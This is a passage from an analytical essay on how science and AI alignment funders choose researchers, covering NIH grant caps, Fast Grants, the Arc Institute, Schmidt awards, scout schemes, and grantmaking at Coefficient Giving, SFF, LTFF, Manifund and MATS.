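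We can't learn much about breakthroughs from these averages. In a Canadian study that Nintil discusses, a highly funded researcher's best paper had 14% fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair of researchers who each received half as much. But in NIH data, Nintil found that researchers with about twice the median funding produced 22% more papers in the top 1% than a group twice as large with about the median funding. The better-funded researchers may have been more able to begin with, so neither result shows what would happen if NIH moved money from one group to the other. Good Science Project makes the same criticism of the studies NIH cites to support its cap.

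NIH tried to cap funding per researcher in 2017, when it announced a points system that would have limited each one to the equivalent of three R01s. It expected the cap to affect about 3% of researchers and pay for about 900 new grants, but famous scientists and universities objected, and NIH dropped the plan within about a month. One Harvard researcher told the *Boston Globe* that a team would always want Tom Brady, the star quarterback, on the field. But a grant panel can't observe a scientist's ability as directly as a coach can observe Brady's, because it sees a record that earlier grants helped pay for.

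The response this time was also divided. NIH counted nearly 3,300 responses in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). About 40% opposed the proposal, 27% supported it and 32% were mixed. Respondents chose to write in, so the figures don't represent scientists in general. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, recommended a cap of three, phased in as grants come up for renewal. AAMC, which represents US medical colleges, shared some of NIH's aims but had significant concerns about the effects on grantees. NIH said in August that it was still considering the comments.

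Capping the number of grants is a crude way to limit how much funding one person has. One MIRA would count the same as one small exploratory grant, and money from HHMI wouldn't count at all. About 750 respondents asked NIH to consider a limit on dollars instead. In R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*, Donna Ginther, an economist who co-wrote one of the studies NIH cites, pointed out another problem with the cap. Medical schools often expect staff to pay much of their own salaries from grants, so some people hold several grants to keep their jobs.

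The cap also wouldn't make panels better at recognising taste. The extra grants would go to the applicants the same panels ranked next, based on the same mixture of taste, standing and noise. Connections might even matter more. In one of NIH's examples, a scientist goes over the limit and her university asks to transfer one of her grants to an assistant professor who does similar research. That might give a talented young scientist a start, but only if they had a well-funded colleague nearby.

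Good Science Project makes the gentler suggestion that NIH could limit how many grants a person leads in a lifetime, or give priority to established scientists who let someone else lead for the first time. The senior scientist could still draw a salary from the grant and take part in the research, though some would presumably continue to run the project unofficially.

The group also suggests that NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks and, in only one of them, give an advantage to new investigators and those with a single grant. If that track produced equally good research, NIH would have evidence that its usual process gives too much weight to standing. NIH would again need a very large trial to learn about breakthroughs as well.

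## What have the science philanthropies founded since 2020 tried?

Private donors can change their funding methods much faster than NIH can. Since 2020 several of them, many with fortunes from technology companies, have set up science funders that support people rather than projects, decide quickly, or let scientists give money to one another.

These funders are small next to NIH, which spends nearly $50 billion a year on research, so they are most useful to everyone else as experiments. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, praised the donors for changing how science is funded. But he also said that many efforts to improve science have had good ideas and intentions but no good evidence of whether they worked (Stiffman 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*).

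### Fast Grants

Fast Grants began in April 2020, when many scientists were still waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on COVID-19 research. Its founders were the economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. They used the grant-making system of Emergent Ventures, Cowen's earlier programme of quick grants, which was still making awards in 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort*, 2025).

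The founders described the scheme in Future, an online magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The application took less than half an hour, and the first decisions came within 48 hours. Applicants had to run their own research group and already be working on COVID-19. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, looked for proposals that at least one or two of them strongly favoured. The scheme made over 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000 from more than 6,000 applications.

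This was only partly person-based funding, because reviewers judged a proposed project. But grantees could then move the money to any plausible research on COVID-19, and the funder required little more than open preprints and a one-paragraph monthly update.

The founders estimate that each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the scheme. That makes 400 to 800 hours in total for 6,000 applications, or four to eight minutes per application across all its readers. The founders gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution or reputation, but reviewers working at that speed probably relied on them to some extent.

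About 356 papers had credited Fast Grants by the time the founders wrote about the program. One grant went to the Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, and others helped raise US sequencing of virus samples roughly sixfold. A Stanford project on a drug against another family of viruses later raised more money. The founders were disappointed that very few of the drug trials they hoped for took place, usually because university ethics boards and other administrators were slow to approve them, a delay that quick funding did little to shorten.

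In a survey of grantees, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. A *Nature* news story, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), gives the first figure as 67% and the number of respondents as 80, which means about three in ten of the 260 grantees answered. Even if the 64% were right about their own work, the share of all grantees whose work wouldn't have happened without the grant could be anywhere from 20% to 89%, depending on the people who didn't reply. The founders think most grantees might have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that some quite important work happened about six months sooner.

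Shahar Avin, a Cambridge philosopher, told *Nature* that an important question was whether these projects produced results as good as those from traditional grants. The survey can't be used to answer that because it has no comparison group. But the founders turned down more than 5,700 applications and recorded reviewers' scores, so someone could still compare the teams that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it.

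By January 2022 the founders had given out all the money and stopped taking applications. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* credits Fast Grants with inspiring others to rethink science funding. One successor, Impetus Grants, applied the approach to ageing research. Asparouhova (2023) profiles it in a survey of early-stage science funders. Impetus doesn't appear to have published an evaluation with a comparison group either.

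### Putting scientists on the payroll

In Collison and Hsu's survey, 78% of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. The two men founded the Arc Institute in 2021 with the scientist Silvana Konermann, and at its launch the institute cited this figure to explain why it would fund people instead of project ideas.

The figure deserves some caution because grantees were replying to a funder that had just given them flexible money, and a changed research programme isn't necessarily a better one. When Myers and Tham randomly varied the size and length of hypothetical grants, academics changed their plans only slightly, although the experiment didn't vary how freely they could spend the money.

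Donors pledged $650 million to Arc. One donor, Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Coefficient Giving, committed $24 million over eight years, according to Good Ventures' *Arc Institute*. Arc employs its Core Investigators in its own building in Palo Alto and pays for their whole laboratories, so they don't have to apply for outside grants. Their terms last eight years, a year longer than HHMI's.

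Arc lets investigators choose their own work once it has hired them, but it decides which fields to hire in. Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators* describes searches for people in neurobiology, immunology and computational science. Arc runs some searches jointly with university departments, so a candidate may have to suit a department's plans as well as Arc's.

Arc can renew these terms, but it doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it will decide. In Manso's model, the renewal criteria largely determine whether people explore. Arc was founded in 2021, so no full eight-year term can end before 2029.

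A second scheme, described in Arc Institute's *Arc Science Fellows*, lets scientists run a small group straight after their doctorate, with a formal check-in after three years. This is a riskier bet on a scientist's judgement than hiring an established professor, because Arc has little to go on except doctoral work, and a supervisor may have chosen the problem.

Arc is growing slowly, as its founders planned. In 2024 it had eight Core Investigators and hoped to add up to seven more. By the end of 2025 it had nine, along with three Science Fellows. Arc Institute (2025) counts 14 laboratories, including those of two visiting investigators.

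The Astera Institute, another Californian foundation, employs people for much less time. When Astera (2024) announced its residencies, it expected to invite about 20 people in the first year to explore an important problem of their choosing. Residents receive a salary but have to pitch for any money they need for a team or other costs. Astera can therefore let someone spend a year on a problem she chose and still judge her project before paying for more than her salary. It generally expects residents to publish their work openly. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that applies AI to science, also employs early-career scientists for a year, and gives its fellows computing power, engineering help and academic advisers (FutureHouse).

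A year is little time to succeed with a second idea after the first one fails. Astera seems to have found a year too short for some purposes, because its *Residency Program* (2026) offers 12 to 18 months.

### Fellowships for people who already have jobs

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives its Polymath awards to recently tenured professors. The University of Oxford's *Schmidt Science Polymaths* describes the aim as betting on people and their talents rather than on specific research ideas.

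Candidates can apply only by invitation. Selected institutions nominate them (Oxford could put forward three), and Schmidt invites the most promising. According to Schmidt Sciences' *SSP 2025 Guidance for Nominating Partners* (2024), applicants send a CV, their top five publications or results, and a description of problems they might pursue. They also name 8 to 12 people who can vouch for their creativity, adventurousness, and likelihood of finding excellent new directions with flexible money.

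This comes closer to asking about research taste than most applications do. But candidates choose the referees themselves, and Warren Weaver's complaint about letters of recommendation applies to a dozen friendly referees as much as to three. The referees may also struggle to separate adventurousness from success, since people tend to call a gamble adventurous when it has paid off.

Schmidt expects winners to keep applying for ordinary grants for their mainstream work and to use its money to test risky ideas across disciplines (Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Nominator Guide* (2025)). A Polymath can therefore fail at something new without losing her laboratory. She also already has tenure, so, in the terms of the earlier two-period example, she can always return to the safe line. HHMI's investigators in the 1990s had to win renewal to be that secure.

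The number of Schmidt awards grew from two in 2021 to eight in 2025. In 2024, six of 117 applicants won, according to CBMM, a research centre at MIT. Schmidt could follow the other 111 at very little cost to see whether the winners' later work stands out from that of people who reached the same stage.

Schmidt also funds AI2050, a fellowship for research meant to help AI benefit humanity by 2050. It usually chooses five senior fellows a year through closed nominations (Schmidt Sciences, *Fellows Community*), and it gives separate early-career awards to postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure. Fellows pursue projects that serve the programme's purpose, so they have less freedom than Polymaths. The early-career award for the 2024 cohort lasted two years and was worth up to $300,000 (Schmidt Futures). The 28 senior and early-career fellows chosen in 2025 share more than $18 million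 over three years (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*).

By then AI2050 had 99 fellows at 42 institutions. Schmidt Sciences credits them with work on safer self-driving cars and with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions for testing AI systems. An earlier fellow, Jacob Steinhardt, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. A funder that picks 99 able researchers can expect some real achievements like these whether or not its money makes a difference.

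Arc Institute has two similar awards for professors at Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who keep their university laboratories. The larger one, described in *Arc's Scientific Community*, is for what Arc calls Innovation Investigators. The smaller one, the Ignite Award, is a one-time gift to start a project that other funders would be unlikely to support.

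| Award | Money | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute Core Investigator | Guaranteed budget for a laboratory of up to 20 people | Eight years, renewable |
| Arc Institute Science Fellow | Salary and a team of two to four | Five years |
| Arc Institute Innovation Investigator | $1 million | Five years, renewable |
| Arc Institute Ignite Award | $100,000 | One payment |
| Schmidt Sciences Polymath | Up to $2.5 million | Up to five years |
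| AI2050 fellow, 2025 | About $640,000 on average | Three years |
| Astera resident | $125,000 to $250,000 a year in salary, plus a negotiated budget | 12 to 18 months |

### Scouts

Other new funders leave most of the searching to working scientists. The Hypothesis Fund started in 2022 with 17 scouts, who had 12 months and $300,000 to award to colleagues with promising early ideas, according to the University of Illinois' *New Funding Effort Will Deploy a Corps of Scientist ‘Scouts’* (2022). The scouts recommend small grants for basic research, typically before the researcher has any preliminary data. One grant went to Yemini, a scientist at UMass Chan Medical School (2023) who wanted to study how evolution shapes the brain circuits behind behaviour. His scout was Harmit Malik, an evolutionary biologist.

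Malik presumably knew enough about evolution to judge a proposal with no data behind it, and a general panel might not have. But a scout has fewer colleagues to overrule him than the NIH reviewers in Danielle Li's study had, so his expertise and bias both have more influence on what gets funded.

Scouts can find researchers who would never apply, but only among the people they know. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and 20 scouts each know 150 of them well enough to judge. Even if no two scouts know the same person, 7,000 researchers have no chance of a grant. In practice, eminent scientists know many of the same people, so even more researchers would be left out. A funder could reach more of them by choosing scouts from less famous universities and different countries.

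The Experiment Foundation gives its scouts more power, letting them decide whom to recruit and how much to give. Under its Science Angels programme, each scout is a scientist who receives $50,000 to $100,000 to spend over a year on projects on Experiment, a crowdfunding site for research (*Science Angels*). The idea comes from venture capital, where wealthy individuals back very young companies on their own judgement. Donors to alignment research use a similar arrangement called regranting.

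Lang (2024), who helped start the programme, reports in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* that it had made 250 grants in three years. The foundation could learn more by comparing the projects its angels chose with similar ones on the site that they passed over. So far the best evidence about lone champions is Wang's discouraging study of rejected conference papers.

The PCLB Foundation gave the Hypothesis Fund $1.05 million in 2025, and the University of Michigan's medical school has copied the fund's method. In the school's *Research Scouts* program, a scout and a colleague agree on a budget and on milestones that the colleague can reach within 18 to 24 months. Those milestones make the grant look much more like a small project grant. The grant depends on the scout's taste at least as much as on the grantee's, so the university still has to work out which of its scientists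 have good taste.

### Paying for a goal instead

Some of the same donors also fund teams to reach a fixed goal, through focused research organisations. These are temporary institutions with $20 million to $100 million and five to seven years to build something, such as a research tool, that university laboratories are badly placed to make. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that the Schmidts' philanthropy spun off in 2021, helps start them. In 2023, nine scientists at one such organisation, E11 Bio, were developing a way to map the brain's circuits.

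A scientist at E11 Bio can't leave its brain-mapping project to pursue a better question. That would suit a researcher with excellent taste poorly, but it suits work that takes many people several years and may bring each of them few papers. Arc's founders saw the same problem in academic careers, which tend to reward novelty over making a method reliable. Alongside its investigators, Arc therefore runs centres where permanent staff develop and compare tools.

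It is fairly easy to check whether a focused research organisation has built the tool it promised, but much harder to judge whether the tool was worth the money. In March 2023, Schmidt Futures and the investor Ken Griffin committed $50 million to start two more of these organisations. The same sum would have funded 20 Polymaths, or nearly all of Fast Grants. No one seems to have compared how much each approach has contributed to science.

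### Do these funders find people others miss?

Stiffman reports that these donors want to support promising young scientists and risky projects that other funders overlook. Those are separate aims, and the published lists of grantees suggest that the donors do better at supporting the projects than the young scientists.

A large share of Fast Grants' awards went to the top twenty institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and UCSF. This surprised the founders, who had expected scientists at top universities to find money quickly and thought their own advantage might be in spotting good work elsewhere. Many of these grantees had little or no other funding when they applied. NIH and other funders knew who they were but hadn't yet paid for this work.

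The Arc Institute publishes enough about its appointees to check their earlier careers. All seven scientists it named in 2024, across all its schemes, already had honours or fellowships. Five had awards from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private medical charity. Four had awards from NIH, including two who had the Director's New Innovator Award, a sister scheme of the Pioneer Award. Two were Pew scholars, and one of those was also a Searle scholar. The Pew and Searle awards are among the prizes that Azoulay and colleagues used to find scientists comparable to HHMI's investigators.

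Four of the seven had earned their doctorates at Stanford or UCSF, two of Arc's three partner universities. The Science Fellows scheme is open to candidates from anywhere, but two of its first three fellows came from the same two universities. One of them, Maya Arce, had trained in the laboratory of an earlier Ignite Award winner. With so few people, these overlaps could easily be chance, or local scientists may be more willing to take a job in Palo Alto.

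The Innovation Investigators are even better known. Of the 17 on Arc's list, eight are full professors, and five of those hold named chairs. Will Allen, who won an Ignite Award in 2024, became an Innovation Investigator a year later. Arc may have chosen him because it liked what he did with the first $100,000, which would be a sensible way to choose people, or because the first award had kept it aware of him.

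The Polymath award excludes most overlooked people by design. Schmidt Futures (2022) described the programme as a bet on recently tenured professors with "remarkable track records" when it announced ten winners. A university has already examined each of these professors closely and given them a permanent job. The seven senior AI2050 fellows of 2025 are also all professors, at universities including Stanford, Oxford and Berkeley.

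A funder that mostly chooses prizewinners can't claim to have discovered them, but it may still have chosen well. If earlier juries were good at recognising taste, a new funder with the same skill would pick many of the same people. We also can't tell from a list of prizes whether anyone else would have paid for the particular research.

Astera's residencies may be open to a wider range of people, since a resident doesn't need a university post. Even so, one of the first residents had a doctorate from a joint programme between Cambridge and HHMI's research campus (Astera).

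The Science Foundation, a small nonprofit founded by an evolutionary ecologist and a software engineer, tries harder to ignore applicants' professional standing. Its 2025 competition accepted people with any level of experience, who applied mainly with a three-minute video. Neither publications nor institutional affiliation counted towards success, according to Plantae's *The Science Foundation What IFS 2025*. The competition could well find people whom Arc and Schmidt would never see. But a three-minute video shows an idea and a talent for explaining it, and is very little evidence of whether the applicant would choose good research problems if given eight years of funding.

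## How do alignment funders decide whom to back?

Most of alignment funders' money goes to organisations, although they are known for quick, small grants to individual researchers. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives on the advice of outside judges, whose choices are listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the judges chose 89 organisations, and 86% of the money was for work on AI.

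Two smaller funders have backed many individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave out donations in small grants, and *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists those for the 16 months from January 2022. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to regrantors and publishes their decisions in *Where regrantors give*.

| Funder | Period | Total | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
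| Coefficient Giving (published AI safety grants) | 2025 | About $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.3 million | 89 organisations | $390,000 |
| LTFF | January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | $37,000 |
| Manifund's regrantors | April 2025 to June 2026 | $2.0 million | 146 | $14,000 |

A few very large grants raise these averages. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, gives medians of $257,000 for Coefficient Giving, $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 for LTFF.

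Based on rough public figures, the main funders spent about $550 million on AI safety in 2025, and less than 2% of it passed through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund. Individuals received more than that 2%, because Coefficient Giving also pays for people to move into the field. The total includes policy work as well as alignment research, and it may count some money twice because some funders give to one another. Nobody seems to have published an exact split between people, projects and organisations.

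### Organisations and the people who run them

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve or reject. She can ask for changes to the budget, or withhold the second half of the money until the project meets certain milestones. Much of the work starts without an application. Grantmakers form a view of what the field lacks, then look for someone to found an organisation that would supply it.

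Alignment funders judge the plan and the people together. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected to Stanford, a summer programme for software engineers. It became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive cites MATS as a grantee that didn't look important at first. He chose this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

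Organisations can get support for years. In 2021 Coefficient Giving granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants in a public database and keeps others private.

### Paying for research the grantmaker doubts

LTFF explained some of its decisions in unusual detail. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, recommended $220,000 to pay the alignment researcher Alexander Turner for a year, although he strongly disagreed with the direction of Turner's research. He thought Turner had done high-quality work in that direction and had found more than Habryka expected. Habryka particularly wanted to reward someone who had shown him to be partly wrong. He thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years.

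Habryka knew less about the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning. He recommended $100,000 to cover half her pay for two years, though he had engaged little with her main research programme and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and her contributions to online discussions. This is almost purely person-based funding, and it depends heavily on the referees.

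Thomas Larsen, another evaluator at the fund, began with the project. When four researchers asked for $167,480 to extend a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems, he asked whether the project would help with alignment if it worked, and how likely this team was to succeed. He expected the method to improve monitoring slightly, but not to fix the underlying problem. None of the four had an established research record, but strong references, including one from someone who helped develop the original method, made him much more enthusiastic. So even when the fund's evaluators focused on the project, they sometimes relied on what people they trusted thought of the applicants.

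Bergal and colleagues reported that LTFF funded 37.4% of applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening. The median response time was 29 days. Monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. The fund publicly named most grantees, but 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish reports on their grants.

Most of the grants with a stated length were for a year or less. This gives researchers little of the security that HHMI investigators have, since someone on a six-month stipend must start looking for another grant almost at once. LTFF could, however, keep renewing its support for people who did well, and in effect it started with small grants and increased those that seemed to work. Turner, for example, received $220,000 after three grants of around $30,000 each and another to a team he led. This approach is cheaper than a seven-year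 appointment, but it may discourage slow projects.

Manifund delegates the decision further, to regrantors who decide alone, although it checks each grant and can veto it. It publishes who gave and received the money, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Regrantors may fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny.

Since the programme began, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Some recent grants went to individuals, such as $38,000 for general career support and $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research. But organisations or teams ran the eight projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. More than half came from Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models and had asked Forethought to apply.

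Marius Hobbhahn had planned to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. But he gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs websites and a conference venue for the field. Money delegated to individuals may therefore still go to organizations.

### One application and twelve judges

An independent researcher seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in its main 2026 round would first need a fiscal sponsor, a charity willing to receive the money on her behalf, because SFF can't recommend grants to individuals without one. She would then fill in a form by 22 April, and the same form would also request a smaller, faster payment called a Speculation Grant.

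About 20 people, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, have had budgets for these faster grants. If one of them approved her application, the money would usually arrive within a month, and she would be guaranteed a place in the main round. Otherwise, one of the round's judges would have to add her application directly, which rarely happens. More than 95% of the applications that judges evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, but SFF doesn't seem to publish the share of all applicants who receive one.

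Twelve judges, called recommenders, could then consider her application. Six serve on the main track, three on a track especially for work on freedom, and three on a track especially for work on fairness. They estimate the value of funding each applicant in numbers, discuss their differences and revise their estimates. Tallinn can make final adjustments. SFF expected to announce the main round's results in September, about five months after the deadline.

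The numbers represent how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. She values the first dollar for group A at 10 and the first dollar for group B at 6, and the value of the next dollar for either group falls by 2 with every $100,000 that group receives. She should give the first $200,000 to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. After that, the next dollar is worth 6 for either group, so she should split the remaining $100,000 equally, which gives A $250,000 in total and B $50,000.

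Tallinn enters similar numbers for the recommenders, which determine how much of his money is allocated according to each person's valuations. An applicant can therefore receive a large grant when one influential recommender thinks highly of her, even if the others would give her nothing, which makes the process different from averaging a panel's scores.

In 2025, funding depended heavily on who was judging. The main track's recommenders allotted $46,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the freedom track's allotted it $1.56 million. SFF's simulated recommender, which used the average of everyone's valuations, allotted the institute nothing, perhaps because the freedom track had already covered its needs. SFF had expected the freedom track to allocate $2 million to $4 million in all, but its three recommenders allocated $13.99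 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track.

Most of these grants were for an organisation's general costs. Three grants, totalling $690,000 or 2% of the total, paid for research led by a named person (David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth). Including one research programme and one university laboratory named after their leaders raises the share to about 4%. Some other small groups on the list may be one researcher with a few helpers, so the true share is probably higher.

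SFF published the amounts and named nine of the twelve recommenders. It gives rejected applicants no feedback but encourages them to reapply, acknowledging that new recommenders may judge their work differently. Past grantees must also submit a new application for more money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) generally doesn't track what grantees do after they receive a grant. This saves grantees paperwork, but it also means SFF collects little evidence about which recommenders choose well. SFF did design a partial check on the people who make its faster grants. When there were about 20 of them, SFF described a scheme in which their budgets change according to how later evaluators rate their choices. This rewards them for predicting the evaluators' opinions, which may not match the eventual results of the research.

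### Company money and an open call

AI companies also fund outside research. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for academics, students, nonprofits and individual researchers. It listed the topics it wanted, such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so applicants had to fit their ideas to its agenda. The same year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies created the AI Safety Fund, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has over $10 million, partly to support independent tests of models' capabilities and safety.

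Company fellowships come closer to funding a person. OpenAI's 2023 scheme included one-year fellowships for graduate students, and Anthropic has paid fellows to do safety research for several months, mentored by its own researchers. Once the company has chosen a fellow, the mentor helps choose the problem, and the usual public result is a paper. A fellow therefore has much less freedom than an HHMI investigator, though a newcomer may learn more from a good mentor than from working alone.

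The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more conventional approach with the Alignment Project, an open call for proposals. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with LTFF's 37.4% in 2022–23.

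The project has £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI publishes a list of awardees, and the first include economists, mathematicians and physicists, some of whom the usual alignment grantmakers might never have met. An open call can attract such people, provided they can explain in advance how their work would help. A researcher like Kosoy, whose ideas a sympathetic grantmaker struggled to follow, might find that harder.

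### Why so few people decide

By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Funders expect to give away more than $1 billion this year, or about $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker. Coefficient Giving has turned down some proposals that might have been good enough, and left others waiting, because nobody had time to examine them.

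This shortage helps explain why a field that relies so much on personal judgement gives most of its money to organisations. A grantmaker with $25 million to spend a year would have to make 1,000 grants of $25,000, or about four every working day, but only 14 grants at Coefficient Giving's average of $1.8 million. The Rockefeller Foundation raised the same problem with small grants in 1941.

Legal risk also gives funders a reason to prefer organisations to individuals. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF, says that grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created extra legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

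Other features of the field push funders towards trusting individuals. Many applicants are too young to have finished much research. Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress, as Habryka's doubts about Turner's work show, so a funder can't expect a panel to apply an accepted standard. And funders want to act quickly because AI is advancing fast. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, argues that people who wait too long for an answer may take a safer job or start a PhD instead. It admits that some of its own applicants waited too long when its staff were stretched.

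Parikh doubts that grantmakers' time is the main limit on spending the money well, though more grantmakers might help. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own, because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. LTFF therefore relied largely on people who made grants alongside other work, with the drawback that their other work competed for their time. In August 2026, after the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, its managers announced that they were stepping back and closing it.

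The fund's name could have gone to a new team, but Parikh opposed this because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, which new managers wouldn't inherit. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, with the old managers still involved in the decisions. Much of it will pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka, which uses SFF's method and plans to hold a round roughly every three months. Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from several donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

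The other $0.9 million or so will help start the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for LTFF. Unlike LTFF, the new fund has a full-time head. It plans to make grants, typically of less than $150,000, to individuals and young organisations, and expects most to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026, and has agreed to an outside evaluation, which Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules for early 2027. By then evaluators will be able to see whom the fund chose and why, but most of the research will be too recent for them to judge whether the fund chose well.

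## What can be read from a short research record?

Many applicants for alignment grants have only a year or two of research to show, often including a paper that a mentor helped plan. Funders therefore also use other evidence, such as references, a place on a training programme or a work test. Any of these could reflect the applicant's taste, skill at carrying out research, or connections.

The most detailed data on these substitutes concern MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving helped to start. MATS (2026) compares applications from five cohorts with later outcomes, mostly whether mentors wanted applicants and how they rated them during the programme. It has much less data on the research they did afterwards. The analysis is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are safer to rely on.

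### A place at MATS

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short and to score the rest. For empirical research, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

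Research experience far from the mentors' topics earned 60% of the usual credit, which put capable newcomers from other sciences at a disadvantage. About 600 top scorers, plus some people MATS added by other routes, could then apply to specific mentors. The mentors ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

A place shows that an applicant's materials scored well and an established researcher wanted to work with her. Applicants can improve their odds by describing their experience in terms a scoring rubric is likely to reward. People who can't leave a job or family for twelve weeks may never apply.

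MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application materials explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. These figures overstate how well the materials predict ratings. The last two cohorts had only 67 and 55 fellows with complete data, and the models used at least seven measures, so chance alone would explain about 11 to 13% of the variation. Mentors also tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything, which makes their ratings a poor measure of taste in particular.

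MATS's alumni have done well. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort, it counted more than 450 researchers over three and a half years, with over 115 papers and 5,200 citations. Most alumni stay in the field, and 10% of those who finished before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security organisation that was still active.

These results reflect both selection and training, and MATS is highly selective. When the programme still accepted about 15% of applicants, its co-director, Ryan Kidd, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. Some of these applicants, like some fellows, would presumably have found jobs in the field and published without MATS.

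Azoulay (2021) addressed the same problem for an NIH programme that trained physicians in research. It compared participants with physicians who passed the first screen but didn't get in. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused position afterwards, and they published more. The comparison relies on measured characteristics, so it can't fully account for other qualities the final selectors saw in applicants. MATS could run a similar study cheaply, since it put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026 alone.

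In a voluntary 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. So besides training people, MATS produces some of the signals that funders later use to choose them.

### References

A reference can include information about an applicant's taste that no CV contains, but the applicant chooses the referee. Someone with good connections can also arrange a short project with a well-known researcher mainly to get a letter. People who live far from the field's centres in Berkeley and London have fewer chances to do this.

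Each MATS applicant could name two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The comparison uses only the referee's employer, not the content of the reference, so it may largely measure whether the applicant already belonged to the field.

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation was a much smaller advantage once fellows had started the programme. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from one cohort. Those with such a referee received an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Where the referee worked did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee in academic AI research got lower ratings than the rest, although applicants with such referees had been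 more likely to win a ranking. With so few fellows, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Grantmakers often ask for opinions informally. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 through Manifund to a project on how AI systems might reason about agents they can't communicate with. He wrote that he had asked several people he trusted for references and that all were positive. But the field is small, so they may have formed their views by talking to one another.

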